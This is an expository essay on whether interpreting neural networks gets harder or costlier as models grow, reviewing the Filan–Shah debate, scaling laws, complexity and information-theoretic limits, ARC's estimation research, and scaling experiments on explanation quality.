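Filan and Shah argued about most of these conditions in 2020, after Filan proposed that developers should check whether an AI system is dangerous before deploying it. He wanted them to have a mechanistic understanding of the system, meaning they would know how its internal structure produces its behaviour on any input. Shah thought this would be incredibly difficult. He had a lot of training in computer science and still didn't understand his laptop at that level. A laptop is also an easier case than a neural network, because people designed it to be understandable and have put great effort into teaching materials about it.

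Filan answered that only a system's developers need to understand it, and that the companies that make laptops seem to understand them well enough. Shah said he would be shocked if anyone understood how a laptop loads a website, down to the individual gates in its circuits, and surprised if anyone understood even how it starts up. Filan was asking only that people understand the intermediate components and how they combine, and no single person would have to understand all of them. Below that level, a rough model is enough, such as one that gives the hardware a small random error rate.

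Shah then withdrew the example. He had meant that mechanistic understanding is hard, not that one person must have all of it. He suggested instead imagining 19th-century scientists trying to work out how a laptop functions, though he thought this overstated the difficulty.

A third participant objected that engineers built laptops up over years of research, and that networks could develop in the same way. Shah agreed that developers could understand a system if they trained small modules, made sense of each one, and built larger modules from them. He expected the result to perform much worse than a network trained all at once. The comparison to a laptop that fell out of the sky does apply if developers train the whole network first and study it afterwards. Shah also mentioned a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable system as a whole, find out what its modules do, and reuse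 them in a more capable one.

The laptop is good evidence that many people can jointly understand a machine that none of them understands alone, so the interpreter's capability need not grow with the machine's size. However, a laptop's designers choose its components and write down what each is for. The example therefore doesn't show that anyone could find a way to split a trained network into such parts, which was the condition Shah doubted most.

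### The cost of understanding compared with training

The two also disagreed about total cost. In Shah's best case, networks are nicely modular and the cost of understanding them grows linearly with their size. He thought faster growth was more likely, because he doubted that modules people can understand would be easy to identify, even in networks that have them. Understanding would then take up a growing share of the cost of building a system. Filan thought this was basically right, which was why he was researching how to make networks modular.

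Shah added that linear growth might not be good enough. If an understood system cost 100 times as much as one that nobody understood, few developers would pay for it. He said he had made up the figure of 100, and that existing work suggested a much higher one. Training an image classifier on the ImageNet dataset cost about $50. Olah and others had spent perhaps ten person-years studying one such classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

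Shah listed several reasons why this ratio might be too high. Counting researchers' time as part of the training cost would lower it by a factor of 2 at most, and so would counting the trial runs that developers use to choose training settings. Counting data collection might lower it by a factor of 10. With all three corrections, the ratio is still about 1,250. Filan expected later projects to be cheaper because researchers had learned what to look for. Automation has since made some of the work very cheap, as the estimate of $200 for a million features shows. But a short description of when a feature is active is far less than those ten person-years were meant to produce.

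Filan's other reply was that training costs probably grow faster than linearly too, because a larger network takes more computing for each training step and probably needs more steps. He estimated that training cost grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.6. The cost of understanding could then grow somewhat faster than linearly without taking up a larger share of the budget, though it could not grow exponentially. Shah found the estimate reasonable and accepted that the cost of understanding might grow more slowly than the cost of training, but he doubted that it would because of the other obstacles he had raised, such as unfamiliar concepts.

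### What later scaling laws change

Filan based his estimate on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls as the model grows. With N for the number of parameters and C for training compute, they found that loss falls as N^−0.076 when only the number of parameters limits it, and as C^−0.050 when only compute does. Filan rounded the first exponent to 0.08 and set the two expressions equal, which gives C ∝ N^1.6, though he warned that this step might not be valid. Without the rounding, the exponent is 1.52. Kaplan and colleagues also measured the best model size for each compute budget directly and found N ∝ C^0.73. This implies C ∝ N^1.37, which is closer to linear than Filan's estimate.

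Later work moved the exponent the other way. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports, from an experiment with more than 400 language models, that developers should double the training data whenever they double the number of parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) rechecked this result, which is named after a model called Chinchilla, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. The original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter under every interpretation of those counts. Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues arises because their study left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the 2022 study included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains.

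Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens. With D = 20N this becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models, lists 5.8 × 10²³.

If interpretation costs grow linearly with the number of parameters and training costs grow with the square of that number, interpretation's share of the total falls as models get larger. The next table starts from Shah's made-up ratio of 100 and sets the first model's training cost to 1.

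| Parameters, relative to the first model | Training cost | Interpretation cost, if linear | Share of total | Interpretation cost, if quadratic | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 99% | 100 | 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% | 10,000 | 99% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 9% | 100,000,000 | 99% |

If the starting ratio is instead Shah's 50,000, a model would need 50,000 times as many parameters before training it cost as much as interpreting it. This is only an illustration, because his figures are for an image classifier and the scaling laws are for language models.

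The computation needed for interpretation would grow as the square of the subject's parameter count, N, if the number of parts grew in proportion to N and every pair of parts interacted. It could also grow this fast without any interactions. Testing what a part does, for example by overwriting its activity, requires running the subject again, which takes about 2N operations per token. If each part needs its own runs and the number of parts grows in proportion to N, the total grows as N². The share then stays at 99%, although no test requires a more capable interpreter than before.

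The exponent of 2 for training is approximate. Liu and Gore found that it fitted two families of models well. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed one of those families and found that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, which lowers the exponent to between about 1.74 and 1.8. For a second set of models, which they trained themselves, their fit implies that this number rises and the exponent is about 2.2. In all these cases, if the compute needed for interpretation grew linearly with model size, it would become a smaller share of training compute as models grew.

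Developers don't always follow the best ratio of training data to parameters, though. According to Epoch AI, the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 both trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the larger one took only about ten times as much compute. If the compute needed for interpretation grew linearly with parameter count, it would be the same share of training compute for both models.

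Developers have also been training models on more data per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that this ratio has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 among models whose weights anyone can download, and recent ones have about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. If the effort needed to interpret a model depends only on its number of parameters, that effort shrinks relative to the effort of training. But the additional training may also fill the same parameters with more features, which would make interpretation more work.

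Mixture-of-experts models take less computation to train for their size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them at a time. Its training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of what the formula gives for a model that uses all 670 billion on every token. An interpreter that had to explain every parameter would have the same number to explain in either model, so its work would be about 16 times larger relative to the training computation for DeepSeek-V3.

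## Mathematical results on the cost of explaining a network

Researchers have proved several mathematical results that bear on whether the resources needed to interpret a model grow linearly with its size or much faster. These results count bits of explanation or steps of computation, so conclusions about how capable an interpreter must be require a further argument.

### Explanations shorter than the model

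The containment argument has an exact counterpart in algorithmic information theory, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Rao proves that if

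K(g) < K(f) − c

for a constant c that doesn't depend on the model, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. The proof is short. If g agreed with f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, so f would have a shorter program than its shortest one.

The error this requires can be very small. A model with 300 yes-or-no inputs could match its explanation on all but one of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible input combinations. The error on that combination can also be tiny, because Rao's lower bound is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which is 0.001 for a model that gives probabilities to three decimal places.

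The disagreement may fall on an input that nobody cares about. Suppose an image classifier follows a simple rule on every realistic photograph but does something very complicated on random static. The simple rule is much shorter than the model, yet it explains the model's behaviour on photographs perfectly. Rao argues that the average error must be above zero even if only realistic inputs count, but in this example it is zero. The disagreement could also fall on the one input that triggers dangerous behaviour, and the theorem gives no way to tell.

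Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Rao reasons that the error stops being negligible as models become too complex for people to follow. But Rao's lower bound on the error is the same whether the explanation is slightly shorter than the model or a million times shorter.

Much larger errors are unavoidable for random functions, which assign "yes" or "no" to each input by coin flip. Rao's proof shows that an explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of outputs almost certainly gets at least a quarter of them wrong. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but an explanation could store 90% of the table, guess the rest and get only about 5% of the outputs wrong. Trained networks are far less random than these functions. The compressed 7-billion-parameter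 model from earlier fills 28 billion bits, while a table covering every combination of 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. A lookup table can approximate such a function to within an error δ by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and storing one output for each. With d input dimensions, it needs roughly (L/δ)^d cells. If L/δ is 10, that means 1,000 cells in three dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in a thousand. But if the realistic inputs lie on a ten-dimensional surface within the thousand dimensions, about 10¹⁰ cells are enough. These figures are upper limits, because a lookup table is a crude explanation and a better one could be smaller. They also depend mainly on the data, and training a larger network on the same photographs doesn't change the photographs' dimension. However,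 the larger network's output might change more sharply in response to small changes in the input, which would raise L.

K(f) also does not have to grow with the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of AlphaZero, a powerful game-playing network that learned without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determines everything about it. A version with ten times as many neurons would need the same program with a few numbers changed. The program describes AlphaZero exactly, but nobody could read it and learn why the network prefers one move to another. The length of the shortest description is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to interpret.

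### Searching for circuits

Even if a short explanation exists, an interpreter has to find it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard this is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer's neurons take weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Most language models are transformers, which contain MLPs.

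Their central problem is about sufficient circuits, sets of neurons that reproduce the network's output when all the others are removed. Given a network M, an input x and a size limit u, the task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x), or to report that none exists. This problem is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe there is none. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class they believe is harder still.

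Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding the smallest circuit stays hard even when the number of layers, the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small. Limiting such quantities makes some other hard problems manageable. Brute force takes time proportional to the fifth power of the network's size for a five-neuron circuit and the sixth power for a six-neuron one. For five neurons, that means trying about 8 trillion combinations in a network of 1,000 neurons and 100,000 times as many in a network of 10,000. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for this problem has an exponent that keeps rising with the size of the circuit. Accepting a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest doesn't make the problem easier.

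Other questions about circuits vary a lot in difficulty. The table covers questions about one input or a known list of inputs.

| Question | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which small set of neurons reproduces the output by itself? | Hard, even for small circuits in shallow networks |
| Which small set changes the output when removed? | Hard, even for small sets in shallow networks |
| Which small set makes the network answer as it would for another input, when given its activations from that input? | Hard, even for small sets in shallow networks |
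| Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a given list? | Hard in general, manageable if the list is short |
| Which neurons are active on all of these inputs and none of those? | Easy |
| Which circuit of any size reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Easy |

For a list of ten neurons, answering the question about removal takes at most 1,024 runs of the network, one for each combination, however many neurons the network has. The last question in the table is easy because an interpreter can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most 1,000 runs for 1,000 neurons, but the remaining circuit may still contain many useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of an existing automated method that also removes one component at a time. The method often finds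 interesting circuits, but they may include unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

All these results are about the worst case. Researchers typically prove that a problem is hard by showing how to encode another hard problem in it, here as a network. This guarantees that some networks are hard to interpret, but not that training produces such networks. Satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, is also NP-complete, yet existing software often solves it well. Adolfi and colleagues point out that interpreters could translate several of the hard questions about single inputs into satisfiability problems and use that software.

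They accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often give conflicting or unfaithful results. This evidence is fairly weak, since a poor method can fail even on an easy problem.

If trained networks turn out to be among the hard cases, a more capable interpreter might make better guesses about where to look, but guaranteeing success would still take an impractical amount of computation. Interpreters of any capability would have to work on easier questions instead.

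### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Understanding a network can also reduce the computation needed to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single attention layer, which determines how much each number contributes to the answer. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

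The researchers wanted a guaranteed minimum for each model's accuracy. Each of their proofs combines a program that calculates this minimum from the weights with a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this type. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

A proof that doesn't rely on understanding the model requires running it on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million. Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found a simple algorithm. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention, and the model copies whatever it attends to. They also showed that if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must be right on the sequences that mix them, so the program has far fewer cases to check.

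| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up components | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The proof that guarantees 95.3% takes about 4 million times less computation than running every sequence, and the gap widens as the task grows. According to the researchers' formulas, going from four numbers to eight multiplies the computation needed to run every sequence by about 34 million, but the computation needed for the proof by only 4.

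Even shorter proofs guarantee much less, because they replace parts of the model with inexact simplifications. Among proofs of one type, the guarantee was stronger for models that the simplification matched more closely. A proof can therefore also test an interpretation without a language model to grade it.

Gross and colleagues expect what they call compounding structureless errors to be the main obstacle in larger models. Each simplification leaves a small error with no apparent pattern, and unless the researchers can explain how these errors combine, they have to assume the worst case. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. With 10,000 errors, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is about 1. In one of the proofs, simplifying several matrices separately gave a worst-case error orders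 of magnitude above the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

The researchers suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, a more capable interpreter could not find one either. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Matching random sampling

ARC, which funded that work, focuses its research on such estimates and aims to outperform random sampling. A tester can estimate a model's average output by running it on n random inputs and taking the mean. The expected squared error is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the model's output across inputs.

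ARC wants to get the same answer mechanistically, by working from the weights and never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum is then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the neuron's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average from 100 random runs would typically give an error of about 0.29.

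The matching sampling principle, introduced in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. In its average-case form, it holds that for every architecture and every n there is a mechanistic estimator, Est, that takes no more computation than n runs of the model and satisfies

E[(Est(θ) − μ(θ))²] ≤ E[σ²(θ)]/n

Here θ stands for the model's weights, μ(θ) for its true average output, and E for an average over randomly chosen weights. Trained weights are not random, so the estimator also takes as input an explanation of the structure created by training. According to *Competing with sampling*, this explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will use it. It would allow good predictions about the model without necessarily helping anyone understand the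 model.

ARC's main published result for neural networks covers MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) follows the distribution of activations from layer to layer using cumulants, which are summary numbers such as the mean and variance. Activations in later layers no longer follow an exact bell curve, and including more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, in the limit of very wide layers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, in practice, the method is also more accurate than sampling for wide networks but often takes longer to run.

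Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of tiny models and says that matching sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with just 432 parameters, would be a major research breakthrough. ARC's Jacob Hilton and his team also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the models' internals beat plain sampling but lost to more sophisticated sampling. ARC still expects mechanistic estimators to match those more sophisticated sampling methods eventually, because the methods work by exploiting structure in the model, and *ARC progress update matching sampling* argues that a mechanistic estimator can exploit that structure too.

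If the principle is right, the amount of computation needed for an estimate depends on how much it takes to run the model being studied. Suppose a model fails on about 10% of inputs. To estimate this rate with a typical error of one percentage point, a tester needs 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 900 runs, whether the model has 7 billion parameters or 70 billion. Each run of the larger model takes about ten times as much computation, so the estimator may use about ten times as much too. A highly capable model takes no more computation to run than a mediocre one of the same size and design, so the estimator doesn't have to be more capable than the model it studies, provided that somebody supplies the explanation it needs.

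### Finding an explanation and checking one

Finding an explanation can be much harder than checking it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes trial and error, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, an interpreter can check a claim that five of a network's 1,000 neurons reproduce its output on one input by removing the other 995 and running the network once. Finding those five by trying every set of five could take about 8 trillion runs.

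Some claims about a circuit are harder to check. To confirm by brute force that no smaller circuit would work, an interpreter would have to rule out about 42 billion smaller sets of neurons. And there may be far too many possible inputs to test whether the five neurons reproduce the output on all of them.

A compact proof can make a claim about all inputs checkable. Researchers had to understand the transformers to devise the proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy, but running its program takes only about 34 million operations and no understanding. Somebody also has to check the mathematical argument behind the program, but only once for all models of the same type. A weak interpreter can safely accept an explanation in this form from a much stronger one, even an untrusted one. An English description such as "city names" offers no comparable guarantee, because tests of it cover only a sample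 of texts.

Finding an explanation for a trained network may even be impossible in practice. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, a more capable interpreter could not find an explanation either. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record new structure as it forms.

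In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director writes that good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he gives a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. If it is not much harder, the compute needed to find explanations should grow roughly in line with the compute needed for training, even though the explanations may be too long for anyone to read.

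## Experiments that change the size of the model being interpreted

Researchers can test directly whether the parts of larger networks are harder to explain by keeping the explainer and the scoring method the same, using larger subject models, and checking whether the explanations get worse. In the first large experiment of this kind on language models, the explanations got much worse.

### Neurons in larger language models

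In a 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI varied the size of the model being interpreted, the explainer that describes its neurons, and the simulator that tests those descriptions. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary of the results, scores fell sharply as the model being interpreted grew. Scores improved slowly as the explainer grew, though Paulo and colleagues later found that this benefit levels off among strong explainers. Larger simulators made better predictions but never matched people.

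Most scores were low to begin with. OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did.

OpenAI suggests that larger models may score worse because later layers are harder to explain. Scores did fall with depth, and larger models usually have more layers, so the extra layers could lower a model's average even if its early layers were as easy to explain as before. OpenAI also mentions that a neuron may represent a concept that people have no word for, or respond to many unrelated things. A more capable explainer might grasp the unfamiliar concept, but a neuron that responds to many unrelated things may have no short description for any explainer to find. Falling scores could therefore mean that the capability threshold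 rises with the subject's size, or only that neurons in larger models are a poor choice of part to explain.

Another of the study's experiments suggests that the score depends heavily on which part of the network is being explained. The researchers started from a random direction in layer 10, had the explainer describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated this several times. These directions scored 0.718 on average, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147, with the same network and explainer in both cases. But the procedure selects for directions that are easy to explain, so the high scores don't mean that the rest of the layer's activity is explainable too.

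### The same test with people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used people as the interpreters. It compared nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of a network and nine that activated it least. They then picked which of two new images activated the unit more, so random guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

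People were right about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were natural photographs, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. Training on 400 million images instead of 1 million made little difference. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. When the examples were synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate the unit strongly, scores seemed to decline as models became better at classifying.

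Zimmermann and colleagues present this as a disappointment because they had reasons to expect that scale would help. For instance, a larger network could have separate units for more of its features. But the result is fairly good news for whether the interpreter has to improve as the subject grows, because the participants did about as well on a network 13 times as large without extra training or tools.

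The evidence is limited, though. All nine networks are tiny by current standards. The basic task was as easy as possible because it used the most and least activating images, and scores dropped sharply for images with less extreme activations. The comparison with GoogLeNet is a little uneven, because the researchers sampled only the last layer of each of its blocks but a wider range of layers in the other convolutional networks.

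### A dip followed by a recovery

Olah had earlier conjectured that interpretability improves with scale over only part of the range, an idea that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, describes in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. In this account, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. More powerful models can express the proper concepts, so they are easier to understand. Around human-level performance, models start to become harder to understand again because they use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

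Hubinger thought the final decline would happen only because the interpreter was human. He found it plausible that advanced models would stay interpretable, with interpretability continuing to rise or levelling off, if the interpreter were a person whose AI assistance improved along with the model being interpreted.

Olah based the conjecture on observations of image models, which he lists in a reply to the online post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* A network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one. Larger ones are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, a photograph classifier from 2012, is noticeably clearer, and InceptionV1 is clearer still. Olah says these impressions were not rigorous, and that he drew the curve for a talk in about 2017 to illustrate a vague intuition.

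InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the oldest of the models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. They therefore started roughly where Olah's observations ended, and found no further improvement. This result is still consistent with the conjecture, because the conjectured curve eventually turns down. Unless someone specifies in advance where human level lies for a given type of model, almost any result fits some part of the curve.

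Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the curve looks wrong for language models. Tiny image models are hard to interpret, but one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones. The post's author replied that the curve could still fit if one-layer models come before the dip and current large models are still in it. Nanda thought it more likely that image and language models behave differently.

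Olah agrees that the curve may reflect peculiarities of image models, and he also offers other explanations. Small image models may have memorised their training examples, which would give them features for very specific cases, and larger models may rely less on superposition. He suspects that superposition is the main factor in language models. Another participant suggested that text suits clean, logical algorithms because it consists of separate symbols, whereas an image model uses many of its parameters to turn pixels into something meaningful.

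Another suggestion in the same discussion was that both sides could be right, one about the number of abilities researchers understand and the other about the share. A tiny language model has few abilities, and researchers might understand nearly all of them. If they understand 90% of the abilities of a model that has 10, and 20% of the abilities of a model that has 1,000, the number they understand rises from 9 to 200 even though the share falls. The share matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model contains anything dangerous.

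### Width, depth and known features

Later studies of language models suggest that some parts of a model can become easier to interpret as the model gets larger. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trains simple classifiers to detect each of more than 100 known properties of text from the activations of only k neurons. If k = 1 is enough, a single neuron identifies the property reliably. On average, larger models represented a property with fewer neurons, although the pattern varied by property.

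This finding and OpenAI's could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other, because the studies used different methods. OpenAI picked individual neurons and tried to explain what each one represents, whereas the classifiers were used to find neurons that represent a concept chosen in advance. A larger model could have a neuron that responds more specifically to French text and also contain many more neurons that nobody can describe.

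The results may also conflict because models can grow in depth or in width. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares small language models whose neuron layers differ in width. Its score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the written explanations, averaged over 100 neurons, and guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary models scored 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667 at width settings of 1, 4 and 32. The wider networks were slightly easier to explain, perhaps because their features had more neurons to spread over. OpenAI attributed its falling scores to additional depth, so both results could be true. Sparsity helped much more than width did. The widest model scored 0.866 when only a few of the most active neurons could pass on a signal.

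Sparse autoencoders let researchers study a model's features instead of its neurons. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. In both, the explanations were worst in the middle layers, but scores varied much more from layer to layer in the larger model. The researchers suggest that larger models may divide their features more finely or coarsely, or route information differently. However, they tested only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, and van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of evaluation text and wording can change such scores considerably. The result is compatible with features being no harder to explain in a larger model, but it comes nowhere near proving this.

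### Models trained to use labelled concepts

Apart from the sparse version in *Sparse Transformer*, the networks in these experiments were not trained to be interpretable. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretability into training, has reported much more favourable trends. Its method starts with a fixed library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. An automated annotator marks where these concepts occur in the training text, and the model learns to recognise them.

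Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how the model uses the concepts. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the model's internal state h into

h = k + u + ε

where k contains concepts from the library, u contains further concepts that the model discovers for itself, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score it gives to any possible next token is the sum of separate contributions from k, u and ε. If the token "Paris" gets a score of 5, for example, 3 points might come from known concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

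Guide Labs trained models across three orders of magnitude of compute, a range of about 1,000 to 1, and measured four properties.

| Measure | What improvement means | Does training aim at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection error | The module recognises library concepts more accurately | Yes |
| Concept entanglement | Known and discovered concepts carry less of the same information | Yes |
| Share of the prediction that passes through concepts | Less of the output depends on the remainder | Yes, by training the concepts to reconstruct the internal state |
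| Alignment with human labels | The words a concept promotes match its name better | Not directly |

All four improved with training compute C. Guide Labs fitted each measure with the formula

m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

where e is the value that the measure approaches as compute grows, and A and β describe how far away it starts and how fast it gets there. The fits had R² values between 0.49 and 0.75, which means that compute accounted for between about half and three quarters of the variation among models.

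Part of the remaining variation depends on how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes the same compute as training one with 2.4 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, but the two models can score differently. Using separate terms for parameters and data raised R² to between 0.62 and 0.94, although a formula with more adjustable numbers usually fits better anyway. Detection and separation depended mostly on the number of parameters, while alignment with human labels depended mostly on the amount of data.

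The company then checked its formulas on Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Three of the four measures were close to the values predicted from much smaller models, and the fourth, the separation of known from discovered concepts, was better than predicted. This is stronger evidence for the trends than the fits alone, because a formula can match the data it was fitted to and still fail on a new model.

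The concept module's drawbacks appear modest. The module takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would take up less than 1% in the largest models, according to the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The report also describes a small, fixed penalty in how performance scales, and benchmark results within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

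The developer took these measurements of its own design. Most of the improvement is unsurprising, because larger models that train for longer generally get better at whatever their training rewards, and training rewarded three of these four measures. The fourth, alignment with human labels, is more informative because the model could have learned to detect a concept without promoting the words that people associate with it.

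The fixed library is a bigger problem for judging whether large models are harder to interpret. People worry that large models learn concepts their interpreters lack. A model could learn a thousand such concepts without changing the detection score, which covers only the 33,000 concepts in the library. The new concepts would end up in u or ε. If they went into u, the share of the prediction that passes through concepts could even rise, although nobody would know what the new concepts meant.

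The measures also cover only the last step of the computation. They can show that a prediction relied on a concept such as "legal contracts", but not how the rest of the network determined that the concept applied. Still, the experiment suggests that a fixed vocabulary does not become less useful for describing the things it covers as the model grows.

### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, such as closing a string in computer code, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed the task to a set standard. They measured interpretability by the size of the remaining circuit, because a smaller circuit has fewer neurons and connections to explain.

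One of the researchers writes in a post introducing the paper that these circuits are often simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about as well, according to a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, so they can predict equally well with smaller circuits, or better with circuits of the same size. This is good evidence that a larger network doesn't necessarily use a more tangled mechanism for the same behaviour. A model with more neurons has room to keep separate computations apart.

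However, the tasks stayed the same as the models grew. People build larger models to do things that smaller ones cannot, and the circuits for those abilities might be much bigger. The researchers also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. Sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, so OpenAI doubts that anyone will build leading models this way. As an alternative, the researchers trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections at each layer that translate between the two. They call these results preliminary.

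A small circuit for one task also doesn't guarantee that each of its parts has a single meaning. A neuron that tracks quotation marks in code might do something else in a poem. A follow-up paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, therefore uses language models to look for explanations of individual weights that hold across all the training text.

OpenAI's method explains much more of the computation than Guide Labs' method does, because it traces a behaviour to single neurons and weights, but it needs far more compute. Nobody has yet achieved that level of detail in a model as large as the leading ones with only a small, fixed amount of extra compute.

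### Explanations of single decisions

Many explanation methods mark which areas of an image or words of a text influenced a single decision, without dividing the network into parts. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested five such methods on 11 vision models with 6.9 million to 302.8 million parameters. The images were chest X-rays and photographs of pets, on which people had marked the infected area or the animal. An explanation scored well if it highlighted the marked area.

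In most comparisons, smaller models matched or beat larger ones. Some models classified images accurately even though their explanations scored close to zero. A correct explanation can get a low score when the model relies on unexpected evidence. For example, if a model recognises sick patients by a label in the corner of the X-ray, a correct explanation will highlight the label and score poorly. The score therefore depends both on whether the explanation is accurate and on whether the model uses the evidence that people expect.

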